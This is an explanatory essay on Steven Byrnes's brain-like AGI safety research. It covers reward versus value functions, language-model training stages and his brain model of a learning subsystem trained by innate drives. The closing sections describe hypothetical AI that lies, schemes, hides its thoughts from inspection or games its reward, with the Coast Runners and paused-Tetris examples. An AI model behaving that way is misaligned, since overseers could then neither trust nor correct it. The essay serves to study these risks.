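# Brain-like AGI safety and language models: which arguments hold without a learned value function

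## Rewards, value functions and the training of language models

Brain-like AGI safety is a branch of AI safety research about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can invent technologies and carry out long, complicated projects. A brain-like AGI would do this using the learning and decision-making principles of the human brain, but its programmers would choose its drives, which need not be human. The main author in this field is Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute in California. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022) announced the end of his 15-part series of essays on the subject, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) described a thorough revision. His central claim is that such an AI will not care whether people live or die if programmers give it the wrong reward function,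 and that nobody yet knows what the right one would be.

The AI that most people use today, such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained differently. It runs on a language model, a neural network that first learned to continue text and only later received the sort of training that Byrnes worries about. His arguments also depend on a learned value function, a component that he thinks brains have and that many language models are trained without. Seeing what depends on this component requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of examples of correct answers.

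### Rewards and predictions of reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent. At any moment the agent is in some situation, called its state, and takes an action, which may change the state and so affect what the agent can do next. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which could be a small table or an enormous neural network and may be partly random. As the agent acts, it receives rewards, which are numbers produced by a rule called the reward function. An engineer writes this function or, for an animal, evolution supplies it. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

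Suppose a chess program's reward function gives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. This function is easy to write, but it gives the program almost no guidance in the middle of a game, because every move scores 0 until the game ends. A value function provides that guidance by indicating how well the game is likely to go from the current position. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the agent can expect if it starts from state s and follows its policy. With this reward function and no discount for later rewards, V(s) is the program's chance of winning from that position.

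Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish reward from value, but much of the safety argument depends on the difference. In chess, a queen sacrifice earns a reward of 0, like any other move that doesn't end the game, but it may lead to a position of very high value. The agent receives rewards directly, but it has to learn to estimate values from experience, and its estimates can be wrong.

One way to build them is to play each game to the end and nudge the estimate for every position along the way toward the final result. A quicker way is to learn from one's own next guess. After each step the program computes the temporal-difference error:

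error = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is the estimate for the state the program was in, and V(next) is the estimate for the state it has reached. When later rewards count for less, V(next) is multiplied by the discount factor. Suppose the program rated its position at 0.6, made its move, and the opponent blundered, so that the new position rates 0.8. No reward has come in, so the error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. The old estimate was too low, and the program raises it by a fraction of the error, for example a tenth, to 0.62. If the game had ended in a loss instead, there would be no reward and no next position, and the error would be −0.6. Over many games, these updates carry the results backward, first to the estimates for positions just before the end, then to those for earlier positions.

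Neuroscientists who recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys found that the cells at first fired when a drop of juice arrived, and later fired at the light that predicted it. When the expected juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate. The temporal-difference error behaves similarly. It is positive at the first unexpected sign of reward, zero when a predicted reward arrives, and negative when a predicted reward doesn't arrive. Researchers widely compare the two for this reason, although they differ in some cases, such as when a reward comes early.

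### Critics and models

Reinforcement learning does not require a value function. An engineer could test hundreds of policies, keep the ones with the highest returns, vary them at random and test again, without ever estimating how good a position is. Policy-gradient methods, which are very important for language models, adjust a single policy directly. They make sampled outputs more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they did not. A crude average is enough to set the expected score. After training, the policy alone is enough to produce behavior.

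In an actor-critic system, the actor is the policy, which proposes actions, and the critic computes the value function. The critic can be a separate network or an extra output on the same one. The temporal-difference error trains both. When the opponent's blunder produces an error of +0.2, the critic raises its estimate of the earlier position and the actor becomes a little more likely to play the same move there again. This update might reinforce a move that was only lucky, but the luck averages out over enough games.

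In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also predicts the results of its possible actions before choosing one. For chess, the rules of the game provide the model. To evaluate the queen sacrifice, the program simulates several moves and reaches a position that has never come up in any of its games. The reward function can't evaluate that position because the simulated game isn't over. So the program runs its critic on the position, does the same for other lines of play, and chooses the move that leads to the highest score. MuZero (2019), a game-playing program from DeepMind, works broadly like this, except that it also had to learn its model from experience.

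In the simplest actor-critic systems, the critic helps determine which habits the actor learns during training. In a planner, it also determines which plan the agent chooses. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, stresses that a foresighted agent generally judges a plan with its learned value function, and that the reward function applies only after the agent has carried the plan out. His example is a person who avoids a highly addictive drug. The brain's innate reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the person has not taken it and rejects the idea based on a learned evaluation of where it leads. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This seems admirable from the person's own point of view, but it would not seem so to a programmer who had written the reward function and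 was counting on the agent to follow it.

The example assumes that human motivation is reinforcement learning of this kind, which is a substantial claim about the brain and needs its own defense. It still illustrates how a system's value function can rule out an action that its reward function favors, and the value function evaluates a new plan before the reward function does.

### How a language model is made

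Pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, involves nothing like this. Developers start with a network that has random settings and train it on a very large body of text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Grammar, facts, arithmetic, and a sense of how a physician's writing differs from an angry teenager's all help with these predictions, so the network learns a great deal of this. In the vocabulary above, we can call the result a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, but no reward has shaped it. The training signal depends on which token came next in the text, not on the consequences of writing it.

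Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of training signal as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model learns to answer a question, where the pretrained model might have continued with more questions. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages after pretraining, that developers usually run through such data only once or twice. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitative learning, because the right output exists in advance and the model learns to match it.

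Preference training is the first stage that uses a reward, and the first in which the language model learns from how its own output is rated. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No answer key can settle whether an explanation of opportunity cost, for example, is clear and complete, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

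Here "reward model" always means the scorer in preference training. It serves as the reward function, because the language model is trained to raise its score. It can be mistaken for a critic because it is a learned network that gives out scores, but a critic would estimate from a half-finished answer what the reward model's score will be. The term is also confusing because Byrnes lists "learned reward model" as another name for the value function.

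The most recent stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the learned reward model with a check. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the model's response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of tests. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the model is rewarded when the function gives the right output for several inputs, and some developers award partial credit for passing some of the tests. In training, the model produces several answers to each of many questions, and the algorithm adjusts it toward the answers that passed. This repeats on the same questions for hundreds or thousands of passes, compared with one or two in supervised fine-tuning.

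It is harder to determine what the model learns from this than from the earlier stages. Lambert describes RLVR as a light search over possible behaviors that makes occasionally successful approaches dependable. He reports that the gains extend to new questions and to some subjects outside the training set. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were the first models to use the method successfully at scale, and other companies soon followed. Both are what developers call reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

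In practice, training is less orderly than four stages in sequence. Developers of reasoning models still use a lot of RLHF, and they vary the order of the stages. Some also skip the large reinforcement learning run and instead train their model to imitate the output of another model that went through one, which is called distillation. Such a model can have the habits that reward produced without ever having received that reward, so it isn't always obvious from a model's behavior which kind of learning produced it.

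### An argument written for other machines

None of these stages requires a value function. Some developers train a critic alongside the language model during the reinforcement learning stages, but many others compare each answer's score with the average score of several answers. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, wrote that RLHF "side-stepped the need for value functions" by relying on human experts instead of machine-estimated values. A commenter quotes the passage under Byrnes's essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Their claim slightly overstates the history, because well-known RLHF systems did have critics, but it is partly right about where the foresight comes from. A person who rates a business plan doesn't wait to see whether the business makes money, so the rating already contains that person's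 forecast.

Byrnes, by contrast, expects brain-like AGI to be a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In his 2022 announcement, he added that its value function would have many dimensions, so it would predict other things besides reward. He calls these learned predictors "thought assessors". In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth essay of the series, he identifies the value function with the assessor that guesses whether a thought is good or bad overall. Proposals for making such an AI safe also use the value function, or critic. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an essay by another author who builds on Byrnes, suggests that a critic governs most human behavior, and that people could read and edit a brain-like AI's critic more easily than the tangled knowledge and habits in the rest of the system. The idea is attractive if the AI has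 a critic.

He also excludes language models from this theory, calling them "officially off-topic" for the series in the 2026 revision notes. He describes them and reinforcement learning agents as "profoundly different algorithm classes", so he doesn't treat good behavior in one as evidence about the other. He argues that they differ because language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation. But he thinks the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, and in his essay on the "Era of Experience" he agrees with researchers who expect such systems to have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models.

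However, *Reward Function Design* extends one of his main arguments to future language models, provided their competence comes mostly from reinforcement learning. The argument is that certain reward functions teach an AI to misbehave where nobody can catch it, and he doesn't require the model to have a critic for it to apply. So at least this argument might hold without a value function, while others, like the proposal to read an AI's goals off its critic, plainly need a substitute for one. Each argument has to be checked separately, because "value function" in this literature covers several jobs, from training the actor to choosing among plans.

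## The brain as a learner trained by innate drives

Byrnes bases his expectations about AI on a model of the human brain. In this model, most of the brain is a learning system that starts out useless, and a much smaller, mostly innate part sends the signals that train it. Desires, whether for lunch or for justice, develop over a lifetime as the two parts interact, and neither part has them by itself. Byrnes corrected much of the anatomy in 2024, and he presents the model as what he currently believes, not as the consensus of neuroscientists.

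### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts brain parts by whether they "learn from scratch". In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), the second essay of his series, he explains that the signals from such a part at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only as the part learns. The same is true of a neural network with random initial settings and of a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until somebody saves a file on it.

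He puts over 90% of the human brain by volume in this category, which he calls the learning subsystem. The cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions, make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10%. He counts the hippocampus as part of the cortex and divides the amygdala between the cortex and the striatum. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which is active and useful from birth.

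Learning from scratch still leaves room for a lot of innate structure. The genome specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns. It can also determine what the animal ends up learning. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. The bird learns how by trial and error, and we would still correctly call its song innate. Conversely, the steering subsystem can change with experience. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. But keeping track of fights takes only one or a few adjustable quantities, whereas the learning subsystem has billions or trillions.

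The steering subsystem is more like a long list of special cases. In *Two subsystems* (2026), the third essay, Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that attaches certain forms for California and Texas. For example, a cold animal gets goosebumps, and an underfed one feels hungry, becomes less fertile, and starts to receive rewards for finding food. Differences in rewards help explain why a squirrel and a person learn such different things, although the learning algorithms in their cortexes are roughly similar. The human brainstem might send a reward for gaining social status, and the squirrel's for burying nuts in the fall. In the same way, one machine learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on its reward function and its input.

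Each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. A dark shape expanding above a mouse is often a bird coming down to catch it. A circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects such shapes and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. This has to work the first time, because a mouse that fails to run may die before it can learn to.

The visual cortex can't serve as the detector for this reflex. It learns from scratch, so the neurons that come to respond to expanding dark shapes, if any do, will differ from mouse to mouse, and the genome can't specify a connection from them to the running circuit. So the brainstem has its own visual processor, the superior colliculus, which responds to a fixed set of cues. The cortex is still necessary for everything evolution couldn't anticipate, like the smell of one particular tree. Taste and smell also go to both subsystems. Byrnes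 says he would build an AGI with the same duplication, though the neuroscientist David Linden has used it as an example of clumsy design by evolution.

The mouse's reflex bypasses the visual cortex entirely, but most human behavior depends on learned knowledge. To reward a person for a good plan, the steering subsystem has to respond to a plan it can't interpret. In Byrnes's model, the thought assessors make this possible.

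### From thought to action

Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, including what a person sees, remembers and intends. The thought generator, which is roughly the cortex, selects one thought from an enormous number of possible ones, limited by the senses and existing knowledge. A person at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't sincerely think that it is happening. In reinforcement learning terms, the thought generator is the actor and the model combined, because it both proposes what to do and represents what would happen.

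Suppose someone is cold and thinks of going upstairs to get a sweater. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of thought assessors receive signals from the neurons active in this thought. Each assessor predicts one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste, goosebumps, release of the stress hormone cortisol, or crying. One assessor, the model's value function, estimates the valence, which is how good or bad the thought is overall. Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard. The thought of a sweater may activate different neurons in different people, but the scorecard's entry for goosebumps means the same thing in everyone, so evolution can build fixed circuits that use it.

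The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with information from its own senses and from the body, such as pain and hunger. It then sets the actual valence and triggers any hormones or reflexes. If the valence is very positive, the thought lasts, starts to control the muscles and brings up further thoughts about how to carry it out. If the valence is very negative, the thought disappears and the thought generator produces another.

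The actual valence can differ from the guess. In what Byrnes calls the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats learned to dislike a cue that preceded an unpleasantly salty liquid. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt for the first time, the rats were drawn to the cue. In Byrnes's explanation, the valence assessor still predicted something bad, but another assessor predicted a salty taste, and the steering subsystem combined that prediction with the body's lack of salt to set a positive valence. The reverse can happen when a nauseated person phones a bakery to order a cake for next week. The valence guess for the plan may be good, but the prediction of eating, combined with the nausea, makes the call feel unpleasant. Most people can place the order anyway. Byrnes thinks valence is usually the main factor in long-term planning, and that the other assessors matter mostly in the last few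 seconds before something happens.

A person choosing between two plans often has to think of one and then the other, such as going to the gym and then going to a café instead. Byrnes argues that each of these thoughts is a pattern of activity across practically the whole cortex, so the brain can't hold both at once. The thought of the café stays if it has a higher valence than the thought of the gym. Otherwise it fades and the thought of the gym comes back. Recordings from the hippocampus suggest that rats at a fork in a maze do something similar, because the cells represent first one route and then the other. Byrnes also accepts that some options compete in parallel while a thought is forming, as neuroscientists have proposed for lampreys. But he thinks that all vertebrates compare successive thoughts.

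### How the assessors learn

An assessor learns by comparing its output with a correction signal that the steering subsystem sends a fraction of a second later. If the assessor for crying gave a low number and the person then cried, it adjusts its connections so that similar thoughts get a higher number. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the body provides the right answers. This process alone would give the brain less than a second of foresight.

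To get predictions further into the future, Byrnes adds a loop. Sometimes the steering subsystem calculates the right answer from its own evidence, such as a taste or an injury, and sends it back to the assessor, which he calls override mode. Otherwise it sends back a copy of the assessor's prediction, which he calls defer-to-predictor mode. The modes apply separately to each signal, so the steering subsystem can override the prediction for goosebumps while accepting the one for valence. He expects real brains to mix the two modes in varying proportions instead of switching between them.

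While the person in the example climbs the stairs, nothing pleasant has happened yet, but the valence assessor gives a positive guess because a sweater is coming. The steering subsystem returns that guess as the actual valence, and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch override the guess with a positive valence. If the guess was too low, the assessor raises it for next time. If the person had remembered halfway up that the sweater was in the wash, the guess would have fallen, and the assessor would have used the lower guess as the training target for the moment before. This is a form of the temporal-difference learning described earlier, with overrides in place of rewards. Over time the assessor learns to predict the next override, even if it is several minutes away.

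If the thought and the guess both stay the same, nothing is learned, because the guess is compared with a copy of itself. Byrnes uses this to explain an anecdote from the psychotherapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder, where he was terrified for about 15 minutes before the fear suddenly vanished for good. According to Byrnes, the assessors kept predicting fear and the brainstem kept accepting the prediction, until an innate circuit reset his body to calm because nothing was happening. The large prediction error then retrained the assessors. The story fits the model well, but Byrnes chose it for that reason, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

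The valence signal also has features of both reward and value, without matching either exactly. It is like a reward when the steering subsystem overrides the guess, because it then reflects something happening now, and like a value when the subsystem defers, because it then reflects what the person expects. Even an override can depend on learned predictions. For example, someone lying alone in bed can think of a joke and laugh, and the laughter is pleasant although nothing has happened outside their head.

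In textbook reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the sum of future rewards, but Byrnes thinks the brain's version is closer to a prediction of the next override. He points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterward as one that hurts for 20. He also supposes that the brain sometimes skips an update. If a phone alarm interrupts someone during a math problem, the sudden change in valence doesn't show whether the last step of the algebra was a good idea.

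While the steering subsystem defers, the learned guess alone determines which thoughts survive. Byrnes agreed with this, within the simplifications of the model, when a reader asked him about it. So in the brain model, the value function determines from moment to moment whether a plan continues.

### A slice of cake

Byrnes's main example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. He ate a slice two years earlier, enjoyed it more than he expected, and has wanted another ever since, enough to drop hints to his family before his birthday. Evolution can't have given him a drive for this particular cake, so he has to explain how he came to want it.

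When he took the first bite of the cake, the taste signals went to both subsystems. Circuits in the brainstem responded to the taste and texture, taking his physical state into account, and triggered salivation, hormone release and a positive valence. His assessors had predicted a milder reaction. He may have believed beforehand that the cake would be delicious, but the assessors learn from the steering subsystem's signals, not from his opinions. The error changed them so that they would now predict a strong reaction when he thought of eating this cake.

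A simplified numerical example shows how such learning could spread from eating the cake to planning to eat it. Each occasion has two steps, planning to eat cake and then eating it, and eating gives a reward of 1. The values of both steps start at 0, and each update corrects half of the error (a learning rate of 0.5).

| | Value of planning to eat | Value of eating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first slice | 0 | 0 |
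| After the first slice | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the second slice | 0.25 | 0.75 |

On the first occasion, the step from planning to eating doesn't change the plan's value, because both values are 0. The reward then produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1, and the value of eating rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second occasion, the step from a plan worth 0 to eating worth 0.5 produces an error of 0.5, so the plan's value rises to 0.25. The reward of 1 is still more than the 0.5 predicted, so the value of eating rises to 0.75. After a third slice, the plan would be worth 0.5 and eating 0.875. Because there is only one reward, the numbers are the same whether the value function predicts a sum of rewards or the next override.

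In this simple version, the value moves back only one step per slice, so the plan is still worth 0 after the first slice, yet one slice was enough for Byrnes. The problem is much worse for longer plans. If each step takes 0.3 seconds, a person would need to take about ten million vacations before they could plan one a month ahead.

Byrnes's solution is that the steps share a concept. "Myself eating prinsesstårta" is active during the bite and also, perhaps less strongly, when he thinks about phoning the bakery. Suppose the assessor multiplies the concept's activity by a learned weight, and that the activity is 1 during eating and 0.4 during planning. The first slice raises the weight from 0 to 0.5. The first time he then thinks of a plan to get this cake, the assessor gives the plan a value of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

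He then imagines a series of increasingly "real" thoughts, from idly musing about the cake, to a possible plan for getting one, to a firm decision, to a forkful on its way to his mouth. The assessors have learned from a lifetime of other experiences that more real thoughts tend to come closer in time to the reward. Each step toward the cake therefore increases the valence, so the new thought tends to last, while a step back to daydreaming decreases it. So the same process that keeps good thoughts and drops bad ones can produce a plan and carry it out.

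Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of this last part, and he rewrote it in January 2026 after a reader raised a problem. A vivid fantasy of eating cake should activate the concept more strongly than looking up a cash machine on the way to buy eggs, but the errand is more likely to end in cake. He replied that people can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish them, and the assessors would learn early in life to use it. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the signal, which much of planning depends on.

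*Social agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the example involves planning. It suggests that Byrnes has simply learned from other people to associate thoughts of food with ordering some. This is hard to rule out for something as routine as buying a cake. But the objection is mainly about how the thought generator comes up with the idea of ordering, so someone could accept it and still think that a learned valence determines whether the idea leads to a phone call.

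### Wanting what innate circuits can't detect

Some things people care about, like debt and popularity, are even further from anything the brainstem can sense. The neurons that represent debt differ from person to person, as the shape detectors in the visual cortex do from mouse to mouse, so the genome can't connect them to anything. Evolution also couldn't have prepared a detector for a credit card balance. Yet people lose sleep over debt, and Byrnes concludes that any explanation of this worry must include how the innate circuits came to react to a concept they can't read.

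The assessors can link a learned concept such as debt to innate reactions. Suppose someone who has missed several payments gets a furious phone call from the lender. Innate circuits respond to the angry voice, the person feels awful, and the assessors learn to predict this feeling from thoughts about owing money. The next time the person considers a loan, the thought has a negative valence before anything bad has happened. The steering subsystem still has no representation of debt, but it reacts to the low number it receives.

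The same process can make an adult cry at the thought of kittens shivering in the rain, or laugh at a joke. Byrnes believes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as in tickling or play fighting. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, describes this theory in an essay for Asterisk magazine. In his account, a baby laughs at peekaboo, and as the child grows up, an assessor learns to predict laughter from more abstract kinds of threat, including confusion and social discomfort, until the person laughs at things that involve no physical danger. Marblestone adds that researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them.

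The learning rule can also connect a feeling to the wrong thing because, Byrnes says, to a first approximation it credits whatever thought is active when the correction arrives. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took the feeling for love, but she was coming down with the flu. Credit can also move from a goal to the means of reaching it. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he began to take it out without knowing why, because the action itself had acquired a positive valence. He sees no deep distinction in the brain between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it for what it leads to.

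In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a preprint of the whole series, Byrnes concludes from this that all human desires come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function, even the desires for compassion and justice. He thinks a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both come from innate drives, rather than the first from the brainstem and the second from reason or a better self in the cortex. Otherwise, he asks, why does the striker care about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills? Any answer will mention some further thing that freedom is good for, and one can then ask why that matters, so the explanation eventually has to end with something that just feels good or bad.

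This argument shows only that the explanation must end somewhere. The further claim that it ends in the hypothalamus and brainstem is empirical. Byrnes supports it with studies that found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression. For most human motives, the details are still unknown. He says, for example, that scientists can't yet explain which innate circuits lie behind his occasional urge to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

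He also warns against treating the subsystems as two characters with competing plans. The learning subsystem can't sustain a thought unless the steering subsystem gives it a high enough valence, and the steering subsystem has no understanding of the world and no goals for the future. A person might consider surgery to alter their own steering subsystem, and its circuits might give that thought a high valence because they respond to the scorecard, not to the surgery's effects. The same behavior would be a serious problem in a powerful AI.

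### How well the neuroscience supports it

Byrnes agrees with the scientists who reject the "triune brain" theory, although it resembles the idea of a learner trained by innate drives. The theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s, describes a reptilian brain at the bottom, a limbic system around it, and a neocortex on top, which evolution supposedly added in that order. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers, and the theory groups brain parts in ways that don't fit their function or their development in the embryo.

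He admits that his own division resembles it, but he doesn't claim that one subsystem is older. He says early vertebrates had simple versions of both, and both became more elaborate. Even fruit flies may have the same arrangement. Smell signals go to the fly's mushroom body, which learns associations, and to its lateral horn, which fits the idea that each subsystem needs its own sensory input. In the human lineage, the amount of learning machinery changed most. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans.

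The split between learned and innate parts of the brain could be too clean, depending on whether so much of the brain really learns from scratch. If it does, newborns should depend on the brainstem and hypothalamus for any useful behavior they have. Some developmental researchers agree, such as Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face or limbs at birth and acquires it gradually over the first year and beyond. But experiments on infants are hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and scientists have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue.

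Byrnes also relies on the hypothesis that the whole cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Different areas of the adult cortex deal with vision, language and movement. If they all use the same algorithm, they presumably acquired these abilities by learning from different inputs. The hypothesis is disputed, and Byrnes isn't sure whether his view of learning from scratch is mainstream or his own.

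The evidence is better for the narrower idea that dopamine trains predictors in the striatum. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes an experiment in which Naoshige Uchida and his colleagues exposed mice to certain odors, then used light to stimulate dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. They used this artificial reward because natural ones, such as water, activate many parts of the brain. Over time, medium spiny neurons in the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to those odors. Byrnes thinks that most assessors consist of medium spiny neurons, so the result supports one component of his model. It doesn't show that the brain has hundreds of assessors, or that they evaluate abstract plans.

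Even researchers who agree that the textbook version of the circuit is too simple disagree about its anatomy. Mollick, Hazy, Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *A systems-neuroscience model of phasic dopamine*, built a computational model to account for dopamine findings that a simple reward prediction error doesn't seem to explain. Like Byrnes, they use more than one learned predictor. One system, in the lower part of the striatum, anticipates rewards such as food, and another, in the amygdala, learns about the cues associated with them. Byrnes instead assigns most of the striatum to valence and a few similar signals, and has parts of the amygdala predict bodily reactions like freezing or a release of cortisol.

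Marblestone is the model's most prominent supporter among neuroscientists. He argues that AI researchers already understand architectures and learning rules fairly well but have barely explored what signals should train a system, and that they could learn a great deal about this from the brain. In Asterisk he lists several findings that fit Byrnes's theory. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution stored many detailed rules there, although these regions also regulate so many bodily functions that they might need the variety anyway. Catherine Dulac's laboratory found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to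 its own compartment of the mushroom body, much as one would expect if each trained a separate assessor.

Marblestone's most interesting case is birdsong, because the reward depends on learned information. A young songbird memorizes an older tutor's song and then practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory, so the bird's brain computes the reward. When the bird sings to a mate instead of practicing, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Marblestone infers that the bird first develops something like an assessor of how well the notes match, then uses it to train its singing. The neural recordings support his claim that the brain can produce rewards through complex internal calculations, but mechanisms other than Byrnes's assessors could perform those calculations.

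Marblestone concludes that the theory has support from neuroscience but is "far from validated in its details". The proposals about where the assessors are and how particular social instincts work are still incomplete, both as biology and as algorithms. He thinks testing them properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also accepts that the theory may matter little for AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without continuous learning or an explicit world model.

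## Why the model predicts a dangerous AI by default

Byrnes expects an AI built to work like the brain to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, including its makers. He argues this most directly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything.) He expects this by default, meaning unless somebody invents a technique that doesn't exist yet.

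Byrnes admits that this is an oddly specific thing to expect of a mind, since most people aren't like that and neither are today's chatbots. He starts by asking how an AI could do something very difficult, such as running a company for years. Random actions would almost never achieve that, so something has to explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may copy what skilled people do, which is how he thinks language models get most of their abilities. Otherwise, it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. He calls this way of choosing actions consequentialism, which is distinct from the moral theory of the same name. Such a search uses any action that works, and that often includes lying. A brain-like AGI would get its abilities from this kind of search, so its safety depends on what it desires.

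A commenter asked Byrnes how he knows that there are only two, and suggested that an AI might also think at length, write down its best conclusions and train on them. Byrnes replied that mistakes would get into the training data, later thinking would build on them, and the system would eventually get worse. His test is whether millions of AIs sealed in a box for thousands of years would invent whole new sciences, as humanity did. He also said that if another approach could plausibly get that far, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. That is a reasonable guess about the state of research, but a new method could prove it wrong.

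### Facts without wants

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes uses an example to distinguish learning from wanting. You see Ahmed standing in a queue, and a few minutes later he has an ice cream. You have learned what he wanted, how to get ice cream here, and that nobody minds. You may join the queue if you already like ice cream, but nothing you saw gives you a reason to if you don't, just as watching water go over a cliff doesn't make you want to follow it.

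This fits the way the valence assessor learns. Watching Ahmed improves the thought generator's picture of the world, but the assessor learns what is good or bad from signals that ultimately depend on innate drives. Such an AI could know a great deal about what people think and feel without caring about them, much as soldiers and hunters work out what their targets are thinking.

People pick up desires from one another, which seems to count against this, but Byrnes attributes it to a drive that most people have and an AI might lack. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up and less likely if someone you despise does, and observation alone can't explain the difference. Byrnes thinks this drive also misleads people about AI. They assume that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%, because most people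 would.

The skateboarding example shows that imitation depends on motive, but not that the motive is innate, since a child could learn from experience that resembling popular people is rewarding. The argument about AI holds either way, because even a learned motive requires some earlier reward.

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would choose those rewards. Byrnes thinks they couldn't give it human social instincts today even if they wanted to. He guesses that the genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

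One commenter doubted that anyone needs to know. People who only pretend to care about their friends tend to get found out, so evolution favored people who really care. Developers could put AIs under similar pressure with better tools, because they can look inside a network and rerun a situation with changes.

Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can act kindly whenever that serves its goals, and so do at least as well as a kind one. He suggested that evolution made people kind anyway because it couldn't write "have many grandchildren" into the brain as a goal, and because people are too poor at long-term planning to scheme very effectively. Developers also normally write one reward function and train the AI on it, whereas evolution searched through many. If developers looked inside an AI and found it scheming, he expects that deleting it and repeating the training would produce another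 schemer, and that training it to pass the inspection would teach it to hide its thoughts.

The commenter accepted that this kind of pressure works only if the checks improve as fast as the AI does. Neither the commenter nor Byrnes had evidence about whether they would, and that question matters more than how human kindness evolved. Byrnes also allows that copying the human reward function might not be enough, because a kind person might develop only in a human body, among other people and at human speed.

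### Loopholes in the reward

Programmers have to write the agent's drives as code, and the agent learns from what that code literally rewards. In the racing game Coast Runners, an AI drove its burning boat in circles to score points instead of finishing the race. Another AI paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Both are examples of specification gaming, and in *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that no principled line separates such behavior from the ingenuity that people want from AI. Developers who search for solutions nobody has thought of will also find unforeseen loopholes.

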